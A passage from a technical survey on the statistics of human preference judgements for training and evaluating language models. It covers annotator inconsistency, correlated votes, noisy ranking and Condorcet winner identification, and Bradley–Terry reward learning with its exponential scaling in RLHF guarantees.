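They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and not annotators' mistakes. The categories make that plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and their agreement on the causes was moderate (kappa of 0.58 and 0.59). People might disagree about two answers because they differ in length, for example, but reading the answers can't show whether a particular annotator would choose the same one tomorrow.

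They also tested how reward models score contested pairs. These models are usually trained on the majority label, which treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. On HelpSteer2, where annotators score answers from 1 to 5, a model trained this way scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. The difference was 1.22 on contested pairs, and 1.34 on those where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. The researchers say the model scored contested pairs much like agreed ones, but 1.22 is about halfway between the averages for agreed ties and agreed winners. It is still odd that stronger conflict produced a larger difference.

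They also tested whether the size of the reward difference could identify contested pairs. Models that give each answer a single reward scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on every individual label did not fix this. Models that predict a spread of opinion for each answer scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, and they predicted which answer people prefer about as accurately as the single-reward models.

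#### Asking the same person again

Repeated judgements help separate people's inconsistency from stable differences between them, which reading the answers cannot do. Suppose a pilot finds that two different people agree 73% of the time and that the same person repeats their own answer 85% of the time. Different people then disagree on 27% of judgements, with 15 percentage points coming from inconsistency and 12 from stable differences.

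*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. They were more consistent where they had first called one answer "much better" (73.9%) than where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%). This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. If 68% is typical, much of the disagreement in preference data comes from people's ordinary inconsistency, and less comes from personal taste than the categories in *Diverging Preferences* suggest.

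People can judge inconsistently without being careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined 44 cases in which an annotator gave identical content inconsistent scores on a 100-point scale. It attributes 57% of them to the annotator having no opinion. For example, one annotator scored a routine exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 32%, people seemed to form an opinion on the spot, and different considerations could come to mind each time. Only 9% looked like misreading or confusion about the task. Because the cases were chosen for being inconsistent, these percentages don't show how often judgements in general reflect no opinion.

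Removing inconsistent annotators also shifts the results. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, the more consistent annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Dropping the inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, removing only contradictory labels, such as a "good" rating for the rejected answer and "normal" for the chosen one. It treats all other variation as real ambiguity. Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, instead estimate how often each annotator flips the correct answer. Their algorithm estimates the correct answers, counts how often each annotator contradicts them, gives reliable annotators more weight and repeats until the estimates converge. Because it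 assumes each pair has a single correct answer, it cannot distinguish a careful annotator with unusual taste from a careless one.

#### Questions with known answers

Known-answer questions, often called golden questions, detect carelessness more directly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who sometimes picks at random, as in the model of Christiano and colleagues. If 20% of answers are random, every gap shrinks by a fifth, and close pairs need about 56% more judgements. The same rater will get questions with obvious answers wrong 10% of the time.

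Liu and colleagues recommend golden questions that have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. In their experiments on the recruitment site Prolific, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than standard attention checks. A handful is not enough, because an annotator who misses 10% of them still has about a one-in-eight chance of getting 20 in a row right. Passing is also weak evidence of reliability on harder items, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports inconsistency even among people who pass attention checks.

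### Errors that more votes cannot remove

More votes bring the estimate closer to p, but they don't correct a bias that shifts p itself. Suppose 60% of people would prefer answer A if both answers were equally long, but B is longer, and 15% of people switch from A to B because of its length. Then p falls to 0.45, and collecting more votes makes the system more confident that B is better.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this preference for length among the common errors in preference data, along with a preference for fluent answers that are wrong. It suggests controlling for length in comparisons to address the first error and fact-checking to address the second. (If the aim is only to predict which answer people will pick, the effect of length belongs in p and needs no correction.) Repeating the questions does not expose such errors, because people can be perfectly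 consistent while sharing a bias or understanding "helpful" differently from whoever wrote the instructions.

A suspected bias may also turn out to be absent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested whether people prefer answers that agree with the user, using the English part of the dataset released by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. Across 9,432 comparisons, the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 16.5% of cases and less in 15.7%. That is close to no preference, so each dataset needs to be checked for this bias separately.

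#### The effective number of votes

Often raters share only part of their error, because the same company trained them or they discussed the task with each other. Their votes on a pair are then correlated, and n of them contain less information than n independent votes. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the derivation for yes-or-no votes. Each vote has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of votes adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p), where r is the correlation. The variance of the average vote comes to

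p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

Independent votes would have the same variance if there were only

effective number of votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

of them. However large n becomes, this number never exceeds 1/r.

Even a small correlation between raters can greatly reduce the effective number of judgements. Suppose 60% of the population prefers A, but the share differs between annotation companies, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Two raters from the same company then have a correlation of 0.1² ÷ 0.24, or about 0.04. If all 150 judgements come from one company, they are equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and collecting more from that company can never raise the effective number above 24. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for the accuracy of a majority vote based on the effective number. By this approximation, the majority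 has an 18% chance of choosing the wrong answer, compared with less than 1% for 150 independent votes. Spreading the 150 judgements evenly across ten companies raises the effective number to about 95 and lowers the error to roughly 2%.

The error can depend on why votes are correlated as well as how strongly, so the effective number does not always determine it. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who occasionally all copy one common vote and otherwise decide independently. If the 150 raters did this 4% of the time, their correlation and effective number would be the same as in the single-company example, but the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time, because the votes are fully independent in the other 96% of cases.

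Pooling all the items to estimate r would make accurate raters look heavily correlated, because they often vote alike simply by recognising the better answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the correlation separately within groups of items that have the same true answer.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models acting as judges. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation averaged 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed on one of these questions, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. On a task of choosing the better of two answers, the nine votes were equivalent to 2.0 independent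 votes. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same kinds of question are worth much more, between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, but the comparison favours people. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from 100 human labels for each question and took the majority of those 100 as the correct answer, so any mistake that most of the 100 people shared counts as correct.

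## Finding the best item or ranking many items

A system can find the best of many answers, or rank them all, without comparing every pair. If people prefer A to B and B to C, it may not need to compare A with C. How many comparisons it can skip depends on whether all pairs are equally noisy and whether preferences fit a single order.

### When every comparison is equally noisy

Suppose the options have a true order and every judgement contradicts it with the same probability q, however far apart the two options are. Human judges are not like this, since they rarely mistake a terrible answer for an excellent one, but the case has an exact solution. Gu and Xu proved that for long lists, sorting n options takes

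(1 ÷ (1 − H(q)) + 1 ÷ ((1 − 2q) × log₂((1 − q)/q))) × n log₂ n

judgements, where H is the binary entropy, and that no method can do better. With perfect answers the bracket equals 1, the usual cost of sorting on a computer.

The first fraction covers the judgements needed to find each option's place. There are n! possible orders, so identifying the right one takes log₂(n!) bits, roughly n log₂ n, and each judgement provides at most 1 − H(q) bits. The second fraction covers the judgements needed to confirm the result. Even someone who already had the correct order would need to check n − 1 neighbouring pairs, and with so many pairs the chance of error on each has to be below about 1/n. The second fraction multiplied by log₂ n is the length of Wald's test at that error rate.

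Gu and Xu show that the judgements needed for locating items and for confirming their order add up, even though one judgement might serve both purposes. They divide the sorted list into short groups of neighbours. Locating takes its full number of judgements between groups, and confirming the order takes further judgements within each group.

| Chance of a wrong answer, q | Locating | Confirming | Multiplier on n log₂ n | Leading term for 100 options |
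|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 830 |
| 10% | 1.88 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 1,500 |
| 30% | 8.4 | 2.0 | 10 | 7,000 |
| 40% | 34 | 8.5 | 43 | 29,000 |
| 45% | 138 | 35 | 173 | 115,000 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the formula is less accurate for lists as short as 100 options. The multiplier follows the inverse-square law, so it quadruples as the error rate rises from 40% to 45%. When the error rate is close to 50%, locating items accounts for four fifths of the total judgements.

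Repeating each comparison a fixed number of times does not make an ordinary sorting procedure reliable when answers are noisy. Wang and colleagues show that a longer list involves more comparisons, and so more chances for the majority of repeated answers to be wrong. The number of repeats therefore has to grow with the list, and the total number of judgements for n options grows as n × (log n)². Gu and Xu's method sorts a small sample of the options to use as dividers, then places every other option between two dividers, accepting that a few will land in the wrong group. It uses the extra judgements needed for high confidence only when it sorts these small groups, and it moves the misplaced options afterwards.

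Finding only the best option is much cheaper. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, proved that when the permitted error is small, it takes about

n × log(1/error) ÷ ((1 − 2q) × log((1 − q)/q))

judgements, roughly one confident comparison per option. For 100 options, 40% wrong answers and a 5% error, that is about 3,700. Their method finds the best of a small random sample, compares every other option with it and holds a tournament among the few that seem better. A weak option that slips through does little harm, because the tournament will probably remove it. Only wrongly dropping the best option is fatal, so the error allowance doesn't have to cover all n comparisons.

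These results assume that repeating a question gives an independent answer. If repeating it always produces the same mistake, as with a bias everyone shares, exact sorting is impossible. Gu and Xu cite a method for this case that works when fewer than one answer in 16 is wrong. It typically places each option within a few multiples of log n places of its true position.

### Why close competitors dominate the cost

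Once the noise differs between pairs, "best" needs a definition. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option with probability above one half. The direct way to identify it is to compare it with each rival, which takes a number of judgements proportional to

log(1/error) × (sum of 1/gap² over the winner's rivals).

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) lists win rates from Arena for eight text-to-image models, labelled A to H. Model A is the Condorcet winner.

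| A's rival | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share preferring A | 62% | 60% | 63% | 64% | 68% | 72% | 74% |
| 1/gap² | 69 | 100 | 59 | 51 | 31 | 21 | 17 |

The sum is 349, and the closest rival, C, contributes more than a quarter of it. If A led C by only 51–49, C would contribute 10,000 and the other six rivals would together contribute about 250.

A full ranking takes more judgements when any neighbouring options in the list are close. Ren and colleagues found that the number needed depends on a similar sum, in which each option contributes 1/gap² for the closer of its neighbours in the ranking. The logarithm also grows to log(n/error), because any of the n positions could be wrong. In the text-to-image data, three pairs (B and E, D and E, and F and G) split 50–50 to the nearest percentage point. A split of 50.4 to 49.6 also rounds to 50–50, and its 1/gap²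 is 62,500, about 180 times the whole sum for finding the best model. A few hundred judgements might therefore identify the best of these models, while ranking all eight could take hundreds of thousands.

Ren and his co-authors proved that the lower bound on the number of judgements needed for ranking has the same form, up to a constant factor, even when a method knows that the Bradley–Terry model holds.

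### Ruling out a rival through a third option

The direct method does more than necessary, because if a Condorcet winner exists, we can identify it by showing that every other option loses to at least one option. A rival nearly tied with the winner may lose badly to a third option, and that loss also rules it out.

In an example with five options, A beats B 51–49 and C 60–40, while C beats B 90–10. D and E each lose 70–30 to A, B and C, and D beats E 60–40. A is the Condorcet winner, and B is its closest rival. Perfectly consistent people could produce these numbers. For A, B and C, the results follow if 50% of people rank them A > C > B, 40% C > B > A, 9% B > A > C and 1% A > B > C.

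Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, work out how many judgements the indirect route needs, a number that has two parts.

- The certification cost is the number of judgements needed to confirm each rival's chosen loss. It is log(1/error) × 1/gap², summed over the rivals, where each gap is now the one to the chosen opponent.
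- The search cost arises because nobody knows in advance which opponent beats a rival clearly. If s of the K options beat it by at least a given gap, a randomly chosen opponent is useful with probability s/K. The learner has to try about K/s of them, at roughly 1/gap² judgements each, so the search costs K ÷ (s × gap²) per rival.

The total number of judgements is the sum of those needed for each rival's search, plus log(1/error) times the number needed for the largest single search. The extra term allows for bad luck, and it depends only on the largest search because bad luck is unlikely to affect every search at once.

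| Rival | 1/gap² against A | Strongest opponent | 1/gap² against that opponent | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10,000 | C | 6 | 31 |
| C | 100 | A | 100 | 500 |
| D | 25 | A, B or C | 25 | 42 |
| E | 25 | A, B or C | 25 | 42 |
| Total | 10,150 | | 156 | 615 |

At a 5% error, log(1/error) is about 3, so the direct route comes to 3 × 10,150, or about 30,400. The indirect route comes to about 2,600, with about 470 for certification and 615 + 3 × 500, or about 2,100, for search. That is roughly a twelfth of the direct route's total. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so these figures are not numbers of judgements.

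A simple procedure gives actual counts for the example.

1. Collect 60 judgements on each of the ten pairs.
2. Drop every option that loses any pair by 40–20 or worse, even if its opponent has also been dropped.
3. If A and C are both left, collect 150 more judgements on that pair and go with the majority.

B typically wins only six of its 60 judgements against C, so the procedure eliminates it immediately. D and E each have about a 99% chance of losing heavily to at least one of A, B and C. A survives the second step more than 99% of the time, and if it then faces C, it wins more than 99% of the time. The procedure usually takes at most 750 judgements. A majority vote on the A–B pair alone takes about 6,760 on the direct route.

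A general method can't choose numbers like 60 and 150 in advance. Saad and his co-authors propose one that works in rounds. For each remaining option, it looks for a strong opponent among all the options and estimates the gap between them. It also measures the option's weaker results against the other remaining options, which helps when the winner is nearly tied with another option. It then drops the lowest-scoring eighth. If the evidence at the end is too weak to name a winner, it doubles the number of judgements and starts again. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs only as many judgements as the better of the direct and indirect approaches, without advance information about which is better.

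They also prove lower bounds showing that neither search nor certification can be avoided in general. In their simulations with 64 options, the method needed fewer judgements than an earlier method that relies on direct comparisons. A 2016 method that first explores and then verifies was sometimes competitive with 64 options, but the number of judgements it needed grew much faster as the options increased from 100 to 900. All the methods ran with constants adjusted to offset conservative theoretical values, so the growth rates are more informative than the exact counts.

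When the permitted error is extremely small, most judgements on average go to confirming the best item rather than finding it. The lower bound of Gharat and colleagues describes this case. When all comparisons cost the same, it counts only each rival's comparisons with its strongest opponent. In the five-option example, the bound is about 120 judgements at a 5% error, so the simple procedure's 750 leave room for improvement.

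#### When the shortcut gives nothing

The shortcut works only if a rival loses by more to some third option than to the winner. Strong stochastic transitivity rules this out. It assumes that the options have an order and that, whenever X ranks above Y and Y above Z, X beats Z by at least as much as X beats Y and Y beats Z. No option can then beat a rival by more than the winner does. If the winner A beats B by at most 0.01, no other option can beat B by more than 0.01, and direct comparison uses the fewest judgements possible, up to logarithmic factors.

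The Bradley–Terry model implies this assumption because its odds multiply. If A beats C at 60–40 (odds of 1.5) and C beats B at 90–10 (odds of 9), A must beat B at odds of 13.5, or about 93–7. The designers of a system that relies on the model have no reason to make it check for the pattern in the example.

Gharat and colleagues found that strong stochastic transitivity fails in all four Arena datasets used in their main experiments, which cover text, images, vision and search. Even so, the shortcut of comparing rivals with each other gains nothing in the text-to-image data, because model A is the strongest opponent of every other model. Transitivity fails there because A beats C by a slightly smaller margin than it beats D, although D narrowly beats C.

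Third options can also help when some comparisons are more expensive. In one constructed example, option 1 beats option 3 by 65–35 and option 2 beats it by 60–40. If a response from option 1 costs four times as much as one from the others, it is cheaper to rule out option 3 by comparing it with option 2, even though option 2 wins by a smaller margin. On the Arena data, taking prices into account cut the total cost by only 2% to 6%.

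### Settling for a near-best option

A tolerance prevents a near tie at the top from consuming the whole budget. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, use a modified knockout tournament to find an option that loses to the best by no more than the tolerance. It takes a number of judgements proportional to

n × log(1/error) ÷ tolerance².

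They assume strong stochastic transitivity and that the gap between the first and third of three ranked options is at most the sum of the other two gaps.

Whether accepting a near-best option saves judgements depends on how close the top options are. For eight options and a tolerance of 0.05, n ÷ tolerance² is 3,200. The text-to-image models have a sum of only 349, so finding the exact best seems to need fewer judgements. If A led C by 51–49, the sum would be about 10,250 and the near-best method would seem better. This comparison ignores constants, which could matter if the two figures were close. Someone who doesn't know the gaps can run an exact and an approximate method in parallel and stop when either finishes, as Ren and colleagues suggest for rankings. If the two methods take turns, this needs at most about twice as many judgements as the faster one would alone.

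A near-best option can be a poor choice if strong stochastic transitivity fails. In the five-option example, B loses to the winner by 0.01, so it is near-best at a tolerance of 0.05, but C beats B in 90% of judgements. It is safer to require that the chosen option lose to no other option by more than the tolerance. The two requirements are the same when strong stochastic transitivity holds.

### When no option beats all the others

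Suppose B led A by 51–49 instead of trailing. Then A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. This Condorcet cycle leaves no Condorcet winner. The simple procedure's 750 judgements would look almost the same as before, and it would still usually name A. The procedure avoids having to settle the near tie between A and B by assuming that a winner exists, so it can't test that assumption. Testing it requires settling the near tie, which takes thousands of judgements.

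Gharat and colleagues found a winner, meaning an item that beats every other by majority vote, in all four of their main datasets and in three further ones. But Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that winners become rare in long lists if people's rankings are random enough. If three people each rank n responses completely at random, the chance that a winner exists falls roughly as 1/√n. With more people it falls faster, approaching 1/n. The Arena data cover a handful of models that differ in quality, which makes a winner much more likely. A large set of similar answers to one prompt is closer to the random case.

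A dataset can have a clear winner even if the items below it form a cycle. In the vision data, Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beats all three. The text-to-image data also contain a cycle, but its margins are 51–49, 52–48 and 52–48. Confirming margins that small takes thousands of judgements per pair, so this cycle may be due to sampling error. If it is real, no correct ranking of those models exists, however many judgements people provide.

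Without a Condorcet winner, a system has to use another definition of "best".

- The Copeland winner is the option that beats the most others. At least one always exists, but several can tie. In the cyclic version of the example, A, B and C each beat three options.
- The Borda winner has the highest average share of judgements across all opponents. It can differ from the Condorcet winner even when there is one. In the original example, C averages 67.5% and A only 62.75%, because C beats B so heavily. Measuring the average doesn't require settling the near tie between A and B. With each option facing random opponents, about 540 judgements apiece are enough to tell C from A with a 5% error.
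- Liu and colleagues study a third approach, which treats the choice as a game between two players who each want their own response to be preferred. The solution is a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. Otherwise it is a mixture of at least three responses, if no pair is exactly tied.

In the cyclic example, the game's solution picks A about 78% of the time, B 20% and C 2%. Moving the A–B split from 49–51 to 51–49 makes it pick A every time. The Borda winner stays the same, since such a small change barely affects the averages.

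## Learning a reward function from comparisons

A ranking covers only the options that people have compared, but a chatbot can answer one question in countless ways. A company training it therefore needs a reward function that can score new answers. The size of the scores matters as well as their order, because training usually balances a higher reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model.

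### Maximum likelihood

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the collected judgements most probable under a preference model such as Bradley–Terry.

1. The reward model scores both answers in a pair.
2. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the reward difference into a predicted p.
3. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%.
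4. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the total loss over all judgements.

Each judgement moves the reward difference towards the chosen answer, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other answer. Suppose 70 of 100 people choose A over B, and the model gives A a probability of p. Each of the 70 judgements raises A's reward relative to B's in proportion to 1 − p, and each of the other 30 lowers it in proportion to p. These changes cancel at p = 0.7, where the reward difference is log(7/3), or about 0.85.

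A judgement that the model already predicted at 99% therefore gets a weight of only 0.01 in the model's update. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025), which trains models to solve problems such as route planning, replaced the Bradley–Terry curve with an exponential function that still gives clear preferences a large weight. The exponential worked better on large problems, and Bradley–Terry worked better on small ones, where overfitting is more likely.

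A reward function can score new answers only if it depends on features that all answers share. The simplest choice is a weighted sum of d features, such as length or number of errors. A comparison then depends only on how the two answers differ in each feature, and every judgement helps to estimate the same d weights. Neural reward models use the same loss but learn their own features.

### How much one judgement reveals

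Fisher information is the average squared push of a judgement when the model's rewards are correct. The push is 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p. These are the distances of a judgement's score from its average, so the average squared push is the variance, p(1 − p). The same quantity that makes it harder to pick a winner also measures how much a judgement reveals about the reward difference. Independent judgements add their information, so with many of them the estimated reward difference has a standard error of about

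1 ÷ √(n × variance).

The table compares how many judgements are needed for a standard error of 0.5 with how many a majority vote needs to find the better option.

| p | Reward difference | Information per judgement | Judgements for a standard error of 0.5 | Judgements to pick the winner, 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 16 | no winner exists |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 17 | 67 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 19 | 15 |
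| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 44 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 404 | 1 |

The last two columns run in opposite directions because one concerns the vote share and the other the reward difference. At p = 0.99, the vote share is easy to measure because its standard error, √(variance/n), is small. To get the error in the reward difference, we divide by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, which also equals the variance. The result is a larger error than near an even split. Moving from p = 0.99 to p = 0.995 raises the reward difference from 4.6 to 5.3, while the same half a percentage point near an even split changes it by 0.02.

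The variance of a judgement equals the information it provides only because of the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. In general, the information is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, a pair that would have split 99–1 splits about 94–6. The variance is then more than five times as high and the slope is lower. Both changes reduce the information, so a standard error of 0.5 takes about 2,800 judgements instead of 404.

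When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison gives information only about the weights of features on which the two answers differ. If the answers differ only in length, for example, the comparison informs only the weight on length. In *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020) add up this information in a matrix. Each comparison contributes the variance of its outcome multiplied by the pairwise products of its feature differences. The paper proves that, after enough initial data, this matrix sets a bound on the error in any predicted reward, up to constants and logarithms. Earlier bounds assumed that every comparison was as uninformative as the least informative one.

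*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose visitors skip almost every product. Each skip is predictable, so the shop learns little about whether a visitor mildly or strongly dislikes the product. (The paper's remedy is to record how long people take to choose.)

### Comparing two good answers through a weak baseline

Suppose answer A beats a weak baseline 99% of the time and answer B beats it 98% of the time. One judgement of each is enough to show, with at most a 5% chance of error, that both are better than the baseline. Finding out which of the two is better takes many more judgements if people only compare them with the baseline.

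The two win rates differ by 0.01. For a 5% chance of error, that difference has to be about 1.645 standard errors. With n judgements on each answer, the squared standard error is (0.0099 + 0.0196)/n, so

n = 1.645² × 0.0295 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 800,

or 1,600 judgements in total. The baseline will win about 8 of its 800 comparisons with A and about 16 of its 800 with B. Nearly all of the other judgements go the same way for both answers, and the ranking rests on those two dozen exceptions.

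Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds against the baseline are 99 for A and 49 for B. Dividing them gives odds of about 2 for A against B, so p is about 0.67 and the gap about 0.17. A direct comparison needs

n = 1.645² × 0.22 ÷ 0.17² ≈ 21

judgements, about one seventy-sixth as many. The direct comparison has much more variance, and it still wins because the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.17.

The 1,600 baseline judgements carry about 5.3 units of information about the reward difference between A and B, and 21 direct judgements carry about 4.7. If a dataset contains both, maximum likelihood therefore gives the two sets nearly equal weight.

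Jun and colleagues give the general rule for two items whose rewards are r and r − ε above a fixed reference, where ε is small. Learning about each item separately takes about e^r/ε² judgements. Allowing a direct comparison between the two reduces this to about 1/ε², not counting the judgements their method first uses to get a rough estimate.

The choice of baseline also matters in practice, because many evaluations compare every chatbot with one fixed "anchor" model. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that middling models make better anchors than extreme ones. A poor anchor can waste a substantial part of the evaluation budget, while a good one improves the resulting ranking by up to 0.19 points of correlation. The paper recommends avoiding anchors where possible and comparing all pairs when there are no more than three models. Similarly, Sun and colleagues'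 error bounds for neural reward models favour comparisons between answers fairly close in reward.

### When judgements contain no noise

If people never contradict the true order, maximum likelihood has no finite estimate of the rewards. Suppose all ten judges prefer A to B. The probability of that result is 0.35 when the reward difference is 2.2 and 0.90 when it is 4.6, and it keeps rising as the difference grows. With many options, doubling every reward likewise makes a perfectly consistent set of judgements more probable, so the fitted scale grows without limit.

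In practice, estimated rewards stay finite because developers stop training early or penalise large rewards. The penalty then determines the scale of the estimates. For the same ten unanimous judgements, a penalty equivalent to expecting reward differences of about 1 gives an estimated difference of 1.6, while one equivalent to expecting differences of about 3 gives 3.3.

This matters when training uses the sizes of the rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result of training with the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by an exponential of its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty. If the scale of the rewards grew without limit, all the probability would go to the top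 answer, even if people liked the runner-up almost as much.

Knowing the order of a set of answers is enough to pick the best one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as a choice among responses with normally distributed rewards. The upper bound on the gain from training grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, until the gain is capped by the limit on drifting from the reference model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the bound by about 40%. The bound is the same for noise-free and Bradley–Terry judgements, and noise changes only the constant in the matching lower bound. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, though the noise was simulated because a large reward model supplied the labels.

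#### Finding the weights quickly

From noise-free answers, a learner can find the direction of a reward function very quickly, but never its scale. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of ten features and the learner can construct any pair of options to compare.

1. Ask ten questions to find whether more of each feature is good or bad.
2. Ask nine questions to find the feature with the largest weight, by comparing one unit of each feature with one unit of the current leader.
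3. For each of the other nine features, ask what fraction of a unit of the leading feature is worth one unit of it. Each question halves the range of possible fractions, so seven questions narrow it to less than 0.01.

The total is 10 + 9 + 63 = 82 answers. For d features, the count grows as d × log(1/precision). No method can do much better, because each answer provides at most one bit, and adding a binary digit of precision to every weight requires about d bits. Making the weights ten times as precise takes three or four more questions per feature. With noisy judgements, the standard error falls as 1/√n, so the same improvement takes a hundred times as many judgements.

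The procedure depends on choosing each question based on earlier answers. With two features, the unknown direction is an angle on a circle, and nine well-chosen questions narrow it to less than one degree. Narrowing it to one degree on average would take about 360 random questions.

It also depends on strong assumptions. The reward has to be exactly a weighted sum of known features, and the learner has to be able to present any combination of them, which is hard when the options are written answers. People must also answer correctly when two options are almost equally good, since the last questions in each search compare options that differ by about 1% of a unit of the leading feature. Real judgements are least reliable on these comparisons, which are near ties under Bradley–Terry, so the search would have to repeat each of them many times.

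Some noise is useful when a system needs to learn how much better one answer is than another, because binary comparisons reveal the size of the difference only through how often people contradict each other.

### Why guarantees grow exponentially with the reward range

For a reward difference r, one divided by the variance is exactly e^r + 2 + e^(−r). This is about 10 when r is 2, 150 when r is 5, and 22,000 when r is 10. This exponential appears in many theoretical guarantees for RLHF.

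The usual proof first bounds the error in the predicted preference probabilities, and this bound doesn't depend on the reward range. It then divides the bound by the lowest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve to bound the error in reward. The slope is lowest at the largest possible reward difference, R_max, so dividing by it multiplies the bound by about e^R_max. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) derives such a factor in a few lines from the mean value theorem.

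The growth is especially harmful when people compare long sequences of actions, such as two complete robot runs, because the total reward can increase with the length of the run. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes asking people to compare single actions instead, which keeps the differences small. People must then be able to judge an action by its long-run consequences.

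In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for a language model that collects comparisons during training. In each round, people compare an answer from the current model with one from the reference model. The guarantee limits how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. This limit grows as e^(2R_max), where R_max is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers, and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed for a given shortfall therefore grows as e^(4R_max). If the best possible answer beats the worst 99% of the time, e^(4R_max) is 99⁴, or about 96 million. Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and say that all earlier guarantees for the model have it too.

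A guarantee is an upper limit, so real training may need far fewer comparisons. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the exponential scaling reflects a real weakness of these algorithms, not just a loose proof. They attribute it to comparing the current model with a weak reference model. As the current model improves, it wins almost every time, whether its answer is good or excellent, so the judgements stop showing how to improve it further.

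Suppose the reference model's answer has reward 0 and two other answers have rewards 9 and 10. Those two beat the reference model's answer 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, so telling which is better takes about 150,000 judgements, by the same calculation as for the weak baseline. If they are instead compared with an answer that has reward 9, they win 50% and 73% of the time, and about 45 judgements are enough.

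### Upgrading the opponent

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, repeatedly replaces the opponent with a better one.

1. The first opponent is the reference model.
2. In each of many rounds, the current model and the opponent answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. The algorithm refits the model to the judgements of that stage. It adds a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the opponent, which encourages the model to try promising answers that it is still unsure about.
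3. At the end of the stage, a random mixture of the models from its rounds becomes the next opponent.
4. After about R_max stages, the latest mixture is the final model.

SE-POPO differs from earlier methods partly in its bonus, since theirs favours a high estimated reward. Because SE-POPO optimises for win rates, the analysis of a single stage doesn't have to convert preferences into rewards, so the exponential factor doesn't arise there.

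A model can still improve by training against a weak opponent. If the best answer beats the opponent almost every time, a model trained for long enough will too. Under Bradley–Terry, winning more than 73% of the time means a reward at least one unit higher than the opponent's, so each stage raises the opponent's reward by about one unit or more until it is close to the best. Chen and colleagues prove that, from there, an answer's shortfall in reward is at most 20 × R_max times its shortfall in win rate, as long as the answer's reward is at most one unit above the opponent's.

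The number of comparisons needed grows as

d × R_max⁷ ÷ ε²,

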